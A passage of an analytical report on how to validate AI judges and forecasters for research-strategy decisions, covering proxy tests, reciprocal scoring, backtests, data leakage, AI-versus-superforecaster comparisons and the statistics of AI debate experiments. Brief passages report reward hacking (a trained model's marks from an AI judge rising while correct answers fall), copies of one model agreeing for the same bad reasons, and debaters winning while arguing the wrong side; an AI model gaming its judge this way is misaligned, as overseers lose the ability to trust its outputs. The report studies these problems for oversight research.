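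The test replaces those outcomes with the assumption that the people taking it resemble the people on whom the researchers developed it. A laboratory using it for long-range judgment also has to assume that short-range skill carries over. If the test's correlation with short-range accuracy is 0.87, and short-range accuracy's correlation with long-range accuracy is 0.44, the test's correlation with long-range accuracy would be about 0.38. This assumes that the test provides no information about long-range skill beyond what it provides about short-range skill. For the puzzles alone, the figure would be about 0.28.

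Tests of whether someone's probabilities are consistent with one another can be scored without knowing any outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that scores on a nine-question test of this kind correlated 0.39 with accuracy, and scores on an 18-question test correlated 0.50. In Tetlock's 25-year study, proliferation experts were more accurate than non-experts and also adjusted their forecasts more consistently as the horizon lengthened.

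I doubt these results apply to AI judges. People who solve number puzzles well tend to be good forecasters, perhaps because both tasks use the same abilities and habits. An AI model can learn to solve the puzzles, or to keep its probabilities consistent, without learning anything about which research directions will succeed. Tests that use real forecasting questions are more relevant, but according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), there is little evidence that good performance on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

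### Predicting what another group will say

Reciprocal scoring doesn't use outcomes at all. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups. Each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly should do the same, because their best estimate of the truth is then also their best prediction of the other group's median.

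The method applies to questions that will never resolve, including what would have happened if a laboratory had chosen B instead of A. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tried something similar during the pandemic. They asked two teams of a dozen top forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under current policy, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. They then ranked the policies by the difference in predicted deaths.

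Agreement alone does not make answers accurate. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. The researchers show that this lazy agreement breaks down if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will do the research, and if everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

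Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss four ways in which the method can fail:

- Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias.
- They may ignore information that they think the other group lacks. Large groups make this less likely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.
- They may put in little effort.
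- They may secretly coordinate with someone in the other group.

AI judges could have the last problem without exchanging secret messages. Two copies of the same model will often give the same answer for the same bad reasons, so each can predict the other well while both are wrong. The second problem would be worst for unusual research ideas. A judge who has noticed a neglected result that makes A promising would lose points for favoring A if the other judges were unlikely to notice that result.

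The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy (ordinary scoring), another competed to match a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, and the difference between the first two was not significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the scores were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32. Reciprocal scoring therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ordinary scoring did on this measure, and the difference between them was significant (p = 0.03).

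This is good evidence that people can make accurate short-range forecasts while trying to match a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence that reciprocal scores can identify skilled individuals, which is what a laboratory choosing a judge wants to know. Results from other studies are mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a study of Australian films in which people earned more if their box office revenue forecasts were close to the median forecast. The same people were much more accurate on other questions that the researchers scored against real outcomes, but those questions may have been easier.

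Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts on a ten-year question without any outcomes, so there is no ten-year wait. But it assumes that the other group is accurate at ten years, and people usually believe this because of the group's record on short-range questions. The laboratory would therefore be relying on a correlation between short-range and long-range skill that it has not been able to measure.

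### Early indicators

A laboratory could instead score judges on early events that bear on the long-run result. If the question is whether direction A will succeed in ten years, an early indicator might be whether another team reproduces its first important result within two years. The arithmetic shows why a good proxy for the long-run outcome matters so much, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such proxies "elusive".

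Suppose a judge's picks match the eventual outcome 60% of the time, and the indicator matches it 75% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the judge's picks will match the indicator only 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. This halves the judge's edge over chance, from 10 percentage points to 5, so the laboratory needs four times as many decisions to tell skill from luck.

In return, it can score more of its decisions. In the earlier example, the laboratory made 20 precise decisions a year, but only 4.8 of them gave a usable result. If every precise decision had an early indicator, all 20 would count.

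| How often the indicator matches the outcome | Decisions needed for a 60% judge | Years at 20 decisions a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always | 153 | 8 |
| 90% of the time | 240 | 12 |
| 75% of the time | 617 | 31 |
| 60% of the time | 3,864 | 193 |

Scoring ten-year outcomes directly, at 4.8 results a year, would take 32 years of decisions plus the ten-year wait. An indicator that is right 90% of the time would save decades, but one that is right 60% of the time would be worse than waiting for the outcomes.

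To know which kind of indicator it has, the laboratory needs past cases in which both the early result and the eventual outcome are known. If the two match about 75% of the time, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 72 cases. The cases would also have to resemble today's decisions, and such cases are hard to find in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

A judge can also predict the indicator well without being able to predict the eventual outcome. For example, a judge who knows which results other teams find easy to reproduce could do well on the two-year test even if those results have no bearing on which programme succeeds. Scoring more decisions on this test would not reveal that the judge can't predict the outcome.

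When past cases are scarce, people can estimate how informative an indicator would be. Researchers tried this for indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views. Eight superforecasters then said how each answer would change their long-run forecasts. By this measure, the average question that came from the interviews and would resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But the measure shows how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about what the answers imply for 2100.

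## Can AI judges be tested on research decisions already made?

New decisions take years to produce outcomes, but many past decisions already have them. In a backtest, researchers give a model only the information available at some past date, ask it for a decision, and compare its answer with what happened next. Human experts who lived through the period can't take this test fairly because they remember how things turned out, but a model can if its training data ends before the outcome. The laboratory in the earlier example needs about 32 years to collect 153 usable results, while an AI judge with a good archive of past decisions could get through that many in an hour.

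### Predicting where a field will go

The backtest closest to research strategy comes from Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*. It has 500 tasks about four fast-moving areas of AI: agents, the further training of language models, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and image and video generation. There are 125 tasks for each of four kinds of decision:

- Direction: choose the line of work most likely to gain momentum, and say whether it will accelerate, fragment, hold steady or cool.
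- Bottleneck: name the main obstacle in a line of work and the opportunity that removing it would open.
- Planning: rank a fixed set of research options for a hypothetical team.
- Venue: choose the conference that best suits a project and say how to strengthen the submission.

In 306 of the tasks, the information stops at 30 September 2025 and the question covers the next six months. In another 69, it stops at 31 December 2025 and the question covers the next three months. The dates for the venue tasks follow conference deadlines. The models have no web access and can search only a collection of papers from before the cutoff.

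Tian and colleagues set the right answers by sorting the earlier papers into a branching map of topics, then using papers from after the cutoff to see which branches developed and which obstacles researchers took on. A language model drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked and revised them. Most tasks allow some variation in the answer. For example, a direction task has an average of more than four acceptable neighbours of the main answer.

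Tian and colleagues tested four models, each in five set-ups. The models answered from memory, with a paper search, or inside one of three agent systems that gather evidence and reason in several steps. The table shows how well the answers matched later developments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Set-up | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.6 | Gemini-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory only | 0.634 | 0.619 | 0.586 | 0.627 |
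| Paper search | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.623 |
| CoI agent | 0.637 | 0.640 | 0.657 | 0.624 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| ARIS agent | 0.641 | 0.648 | 0.623 | 0.626 |

The agents scored only 0.022 higher on average than the same models working from memory. On the direction tasks, which are the most relevant to a laboratory, no model's score varied by more than 0.016 across the five set-ups.

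It is hard to tell how good a score of 0.63 is. For direction tasks, the score measures how closely the wording of an answer resembles the wording of the target, and two passages about AI agents will resemble each other somewhat even if they recommend different things. Planning scores are easier to interpret. Each averages whether the top option is right, the share of options in the right position (with half credit for the others), and the share of pairs in the right order. With five options, a random ranking scores (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.43, on average. GLM-4.6 scored 0.45 from memory, barely above chance, while GPT-5.2 scored between 0.55 and 0.59.

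The models therefore seem to have some foresight in planning, but they chose the wrong top priority in 47% to 59% of answers, depending on the set-up. The five set-ups don't include a simple rule, such as always ranking the busiest topic first, so the results don't show whether the models do better than such a rule.

A separate score, based on ratings by three researchers, estimated how persuasive a reviewer would find each answer. Its rank correlation with how well the answers matched later developments was only 0.089. In one planning answer, the model cited strong evidence but ranked the gap in evaluating robots and other embodied systems last, because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first. The same evidence about the tools could support either ranking, since immature tools can be a reason to wait or a reason to invest.

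### Predicting what reviewers will think

A laboratory may also want to know whether a planned experiment could test its idea. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It kept 1,099 whose reviewers broadly agreed and gave clearly high or low marks for soundness. A language model then turned each paper back into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results.

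Twelve AI models judged the proposals. With standard instructions, they approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones.

The reviewers had seen full papers with results, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The table shows approvals for those 327 proposals, with the reviewers' marks as the standard. The researchers' row is calculated from the published rates.

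| Judge | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average model, standard instructions | 65% | 84% |
| Average model, strict instructions | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, standard instructions | 27% | 56% |
| Human researchers | 8% | 58% |

With strict instructions, the models approved fewer proposals but were no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. The gap between their approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 percentage points with standard instructions and 11 with strict ones, compared with 50 for the researchers. Part of the researchers' lead may come from sharing the reviewers' habits and conventions, and newer models may have narrowed it.

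The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

A judge's optimism matters less when choosing between two directions, because a judge that is equally optimistic about both can still rank them correctly. It matters more when deciding whether to fund anything at all. Poor discrimination is a problem in both cases.

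### Predicting which idea will score higher

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two methods from the same paper did better on most of that paper's benchmarks. The methods might be, for example, two ways of getting a model to bypass its safety training. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after June 2024, the stated end of GPT-4.1's training data.

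GPT-4.1 with a paper search got about 52% right, and 77% after further training on 6,000 older pairs. As in the study by Pan and colleagues, an answer counted only if it was right in both orders, so guessing would have scored 25%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random, but that is true only if those models nearly always gave the same answer in both orders.

The comparison with people was much smaller. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority votes of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 3.6% of the time. If the system's mistakes and the experts' were unrelated, the system's lead was about 1.5 standard errors, too small to settle which is better.

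Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least that many right 8% of the time. The sample was small because researchers had needed an average of 103 hours per idea to carry out the experiments.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. A small model trained on most of these pairs got 77.1% of the remaining 869 right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training and test pairs came from the same years, so the small model could have learned what worked in that period.

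On 705 pairs from other fields, reported in 2024 or later, the same small model got only 45.7% right, about the same as GPT-5. This set also included pairs with closer results, which probably explains some of the drop in accuracy. Another version of the model got 67.5% right on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without training on them, so some of the skill carries over to new data.

These studies avoid the problem of the untried option because researchers had tested both methods. This was possible because the comparisons take few resources and most of the methods had worked well enough for someone to publish them. Two-year programmes take many more resources to compare, and a choice between them can include ideas that don't work.

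### What the right answers measure

Each of these backtests counts something different as the right answer, and none of them measures which direction would have been the better choice.

| Backtest | What counts as right | Why the better choice could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | What later papers worked on | Researchers may crowd into a fashionable topic |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' marks for soundness | A sound experiment may test an unimportant idea |
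| Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues | The higher benchmark score | The lower-scoring method may lead to more later |

The gap is widest for predictions about where a field will go. Suppose a judge correctly predicts that hundreds of groups will work on direction A over the next year. That could be a reason for a laboratory to choose B, because A will progress without it. A judge who recommended B for this reason would score low on ForeSci, while one who predicted research trends perfectly could still give the laboratory poor advice. ForeSci also partly tests whether a model knows what people are working on now, because many of the papers that appeared within six months of the cutoff must have come from projects already under way.

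A laboratory could use these labels as early indicators, but nobody can measure how often the labels match the better choice without knowing which choices were better.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model may do well on a backtest because it has read about the outcome. Telling it to ignore everything after a cutoff date doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from before the cutoff.

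*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several less obvious leaks. The training-data cutoff a developer states for a model is only approximate. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model produced the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though earlier reports could have been enough for a correct guess.

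Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But a forecaster who knows that a 2025 backtest includes only resolved questions can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a laboratory in 2026 asks whether direction A will produce a breakthrough by 2030, and includes only questions that have already resolved, the answer has to be yes.

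Tian and colleagues used models with stated cutoffs before 30 September 2025. They also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for papers, methods and systems that first appeared after the task's cutoff, and found no confirmed leaks. But they acknowledge that "training-corpus contamination remains unmeasured". A model trained on later papers could benefit from them without naming them, since it may favour the topics that appear most in its training data.

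Leakage also undermines some of the stronger claims about AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that papers that report AI beating top human forecasters rely on backtests, many with acknowledged leakage problems.

The safest approach is to use only outcomes from after the model's release, but then the laboratory has to wait for them. In December 2026, it can test a model released in June 2026 on outcomes up to six months ahead. To test ten-year foresight in the same way, it would need a model trained only on text from before 2017. Such a model would be trained on far less text, and its record would be little evidence of how well the current model the laboratory wants to use would perform.

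A laboratory could partly avoid this problem by asking a model about the laboratory's own past decisions whose outcomes were never made public, much as Wen and colleagues did with unpublished ideas. The model's training data would still cover how the wider field had developed since then.

### Many answers, few episodes

An AI judge can answer the same question a thousand times, but the world produced only one outcome. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked each model for five forecasts on every question and averaged them. This reduces the random variation in a model's answers but adds no new events. If a test covers E independent episodes with R runs on each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

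B/E + W/(E × R)

where B is the variance between episodes and W is the variance between runs on the same episode. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time, and four-fifths of the variance is between episodes. With 20 episodes and one run on each, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 11.0 percentage points. Running the judge 1,000 times on each episode only reduces the error to 9.8 points, whereas adding 20 more episodes, with one run on each, reduces it to 7.7 points.

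Tian and colleagues scored the same 500 answers five times, and the average match to later developments never changed by more than 0.014 for any combination of set-up and task type. The scoring is therefore repeatable, but rescoring the same answers doesn't test whether the same systems would have done best in a different half-year.

Adding more questions about the same period also has limited value, because a single assumption can again decide many of the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends testing over several separate periods, with the model forecasting from a different date for each.

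ForeSci's 375 tasks outside the venue family all concern the six months from October 2025 to March 2026. A model that happened to expect one broad trend in that period could therefore do well on many of them. Even a correlation of 0.05 between task results would make the full set of 500 tasks equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

Deep learning began to take over AI research in 2012, which leaves only seven separate two-year periods to draw on. Suppose an archive held 20 well-documented strategic decisions from each period, with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions in the same period and none between decisions in different periods. The 140 decisions would carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, enough to detect a judge who is right about 73% of the time but not one who is right 60% of the time. Medicine and chemistry have longer histories, but a laboratory that used them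 would have to assume that skill in those fields carries over to AI.

### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid leakage. On short-range questions like these, the best AI systems now do about as well as skilled human forecasters. As recently as Lu's 2025 study, the best models did significantly worse than experts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark. ForecastBench combines questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. A test of whether the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. On the platform questions,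 Cassi's system was the first AI system the Institute had seen rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Doing well on the platform questions may not require much independent judgment, because forecasters can see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close, so their similar scores could partly reflect how closely both followed the market.

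The company Good Judgment, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, disputes the claim of parity. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch points out that the superforecasters' predictions are two years old and that the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a comparison with "a frozen human baseline". Hatch wants both sides to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information.

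Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, since it owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and is developing its own AI forecasting tools. But the Forecasting Research Institute makes much the same point about its own results, saying that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection weakens the evidence for parity but does not show that superforecasters are still ahead.

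Metaculus runs a contest closer to the one Hatch proposes, with people and AI systems answering the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so the bots could have been slightly better or worse than the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the 2026 contest.

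Hatch notes that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so this contest doesn't settle the dispute between Good Judgment and the Institute. The contest does suggest that a laboratory wanting forecasts for the next few months has about as much reason to consult a leading AI system as a team of skilled people. For a two-year research programme, the laboratory would again have to assume that skill at short-range forecasts carries over to longer ones, and the 0.44 correlation between short-term and long-term discrimination was measured in human specialists, not AI systems.

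## What do debate experiments show about debaters and judges?

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can collect hundreds of judgments quickly. But the effects they look for are often only five or ten percentage points, and a few hundred judgments may be too few to detect them.

### How many judgments a comparison takes

When an experiment compares two protocols, such as debate and consultancy, luck affects the results of both. If judges are right with probability p₁ under one protocol and p₂ under the other, the number of independent judgments needed for each protocol is

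n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 2.80 again corresponds to a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The test is two-sided because debate could also make judges worse. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 65% takes about 1,470 judgments per protocol, and distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350. Fewer judgments can be enough if the same judges answer before and after a debate, or if both protocols use the same questions.

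### Human judges before and after a debate

In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

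The study analysed 507 participants, but only 92 were in the main debate condition. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 switched to the right one and four to the wrong one. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

Because the researchers ran many tests, they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a group of tests by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The corrected p-value is .028, so the result remains significant. With a quarter of the judges changing their answers, a group of 92 is large enough to reliably detect a rise of about 14 points, or about 19 after correcting for ten tests. A study this small reaches significance only when the measured rise is large, so the true effect may well be smaller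 than 16 points.

The comparison with consultancy is less clear. Accuracy among the 80 participants who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their final accuracy was 9 points below the debate group's, but the groups were too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 21 points.

The published percentages also show that, compared with a single adviser (consultancy), debate mainly helped judges who were already right keep their answer. Only 11% of them abandoned it after a debate, compared with 44% after consultancy. Among judges who started out wrong, 35% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41% after consultancy.

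Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, with a reported p-value of 1.0. That p-value tests whether 58.4% is better than guessing, not whether accuracy rose, and it would be about 0.14 without the correction. The result is therefore weak evidence that the benefit carries over, not evidence against it. Carro and colleagues argue that it carries over because the two debate groups ended with almost the same accuracy. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and the second group started nine points higher.

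The study's largest gain came from putting participants into groups of three and weighting their votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). These 72 groups reuse participants from the main debate condition and two other conditions, so they don't independently confirm the first result.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

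If the sessions were independent, the ten-point gap in final accuracy would have a p-value of about 0.0014 and would remain significant after a correction for 30 tests. But each person judged several claims, and several people judged each claim. The researchers' regression models allow for differences between participants but not between claims. If two judgments of the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the 448 sessions would provide only as much information as about 290 independent ones, though the loss would be smaller if both protocols used the same claims equally often.

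A bigger problem is that the two groups of judges differed. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Part of debate's lead could therefore come from practice or from better judges. The two groups' similar accuracy before the sessions is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they were equally good at weighing arguments.

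Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The study was too small to establish that these leads differ, and its test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.13.

The last column of the table shows the smallest difference that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming independent judgments and no correction for multiple tests.

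| Comparison | Judgments | Measured difference | Detectable difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carro and colleagues: before and after debate | 92 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Same study: related subtopic against guessing | 89 | 8 points | 15 points |
| Same study: debate against consultancy | 92 and 80 | 9 points | 21 points |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate against consultancy | 448 and 448 | 10 points | 9 points |
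| Same study: debate's lead among mainstream judges against its lead among sceptics | 448 and 448 | 10 points | 18 points |

### AI judges

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates while imitating the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. If the AI judges also made 448 judgments, these gaps are just large enough to detect, since the minimum would be about 8 points.

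It is unclear why a persona would help so much. The study tested personas on only one model, GPT-4o, and the same model supplied both debaters. In the 2026 study, AI judges with beliefs planted by the researchers ended up about as accurate as humans.

That study collected more than 75,000 AI judgments, but they covered only 100 subtopics. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). Only the first result passes the 5% threshold, but the two effects are about the same size. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 wrong answers and abandoned two right ones, while Claude corrected five and abandoned 17. Tests of this size could reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more, so debate may also have affected the three other commercial models, whose accuracy changed less.

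A more basic problem with the small open models was that the order of the arguments affected their verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second. The researchers averaged over both orders, which gives a fair estimate of accuracy but doesn't make the judge more reliable on a single debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. They tested three pairings of debater and judge on 976 programming problems and two on 120 logic puzzles. They used the same problems for debate and consultancy, and corrected for multiple tests.

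The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised it by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, it changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points. These null results are fairly informative because both protocols were tested on the same problems. If the two protocols lead to different verdicts on one problem in ten, 976 problems are enough to detect a change in accuracy of about 3 points.

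Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one pairing where debate didn't help, judges did their own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed consultancy verdicts but only 16–31% of the debate verdicts. Judges gained mainly from hearing a better-informed opinion, and later rebuttals made almost no difference.

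This explanation, which Elasky and colleagues call a hypothesis, rests on five pairings, however many problems each one solved. Even if the critic's advantage were unrelated to the results, there would be a one in ten chance that the three pairings that improved were also the three with the largest advantage.

### Why debaters are harder to validate

A judge decides which answer is correct, and that decision later turns out to be right or wrong. A debater with an assigned side doesn't choose which answer to defend, so a win means only that the judge decided in its favour.

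Ratings based on debate wins settle quickly because they don't need real-world outcomes. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports that an AI system won 17 of 20 debates against human-written cases, which would happen only about 0.1% of the time if each debate were a coin flip. The judge was also an AI model. The researchers had other models judge the same 20 transcripts, which tests whether the result depends on the judge. None of this tests whether the winning policies would have worked.

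In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed answers. Four models debated one another, and each argued both sides. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates. After ties were dropped, 185 results were enough to show significant differences between all six pairs of debaters, after a correction for multiple tests.

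The experiments could not measure whether the judge's verdicts were right. When the same question was repeated, the judge chose the same position 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the format, regardless of who argued for it. Most verdicts therefore depended more on the question and the judge's existing views than on the debaters. Debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed, but when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

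A better win rate can even go with worse verdicts. Suppose a debater argues the right side half the time, winning with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. Then

win rate = (a + b)/2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

| Debater | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Win rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Y | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |

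Debater X would have a much higher rating than Debater Y, but a laboratory would make better decisions from debates with Y. This is because a debater who wins while arguing for the wrong answer gets a higher rating but makes the judge less accurate.

Training models to win debates can also make judges more accurate, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind trained a single model to earn high marks from an AI judge on mathematics problems, and the marks kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. The researchers could see the gap because the mathematics problems had known answers, but on strategic decisions a laboratory would see only the rising marks.

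### Separating the debater from the judge

To measure what a debater contributes, an experiment has to change one part of the debate at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Debate or no debate | Judge and question | What debate adds |
| The debater | Judge, opponent, question and side | What this debater adds |
| The debater's side | Judge, opponent and question | Whether its wins follow the truth |
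| The judge | The transcript | What the judge adds |

The experiment should also swap the order of the arguments, since some judges favour the first speaker and others the last. An AI judge can answer the same question with and without a debate, starting fresh each time. A person would remember the first version, so either different people have to judge each version or the same person has to answer before and after the debate.

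An experiment needs far fewer questions if the judge answers each one both with and without the debater. By the one-sided standard used for most of the earlier sample sizes, showing that a debater raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 60% takes about 303 questions with the debater and another 303 without. If the judge answers every question both ways and a quarter of the results change between right and wrong, 153 questions are enough.

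But a result from one judge may not hold for another. If the laboratory wants a conclusion that covers new judges and new questions, it has to treat both as samples from larger groups. With J judges who each consider all Q questions with and without debate, the standard error of debate's average effect is

√(V_Q/Q + V_J/J + V_E/(Q × J))

Here V_Q is the variance of the effect between questions, V_J is its variance between judges, and V_E is the remaining variance. For the eight AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested without planted beliefs, the effect of debate ranged from +6 to −25 points, with a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between judges, 30 between questions and 63 for the remaining variation (the last two figures are invented).

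| Questions | Judges | Total judgments | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 6.1 points |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 4.0 points |

Only the last design could reliably detect a ten-point effect. Treating its 4,000 judgments as independent would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, which would make the result look far more certain than it is. It may also be difficult to find 20 AI judges that really differ. A laboratory that plans to use only one judge can leave out the term for judges, but would have to repeat the experiment whenever it replaced that judge.

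### From questions with answers to strategic ones

Success on questions with known answers shows that a judge can use arguments to find facts, and that false arguments don't usually win. A debate about research strategy requires both, because much of it will concern facts, such as what an earlier experiment found or how much computing power a project needs.

On factual questions, at least one debater often knows the answer or can work it out, but when two debaters argue about which research direction will succeed, neither may know. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers. They suggest that a critic could also expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a flaw in an experiment, but they did not test this. A laboratory would need resolved strategic decisions, or at least backtests on old ones, to find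 out whether an AI critic is better than the judge at recognising good strategies.

Luck also makes any benefit from debate harder to detect. In the earlier example, even a judge who always recognised the better option looked only 78% accurate in the cases where exactly one option succeeded. If debate helped a judge recognise the better option ten percentage points more often, measured accuracy would rise by only 5.6 points. Detecting that rise would take about 500 such cases instead of 153, if a quarter of the results still changed. Collecting them would take more than 400 years at a rate of 1.2 decisions a year in which someone had tried both options.

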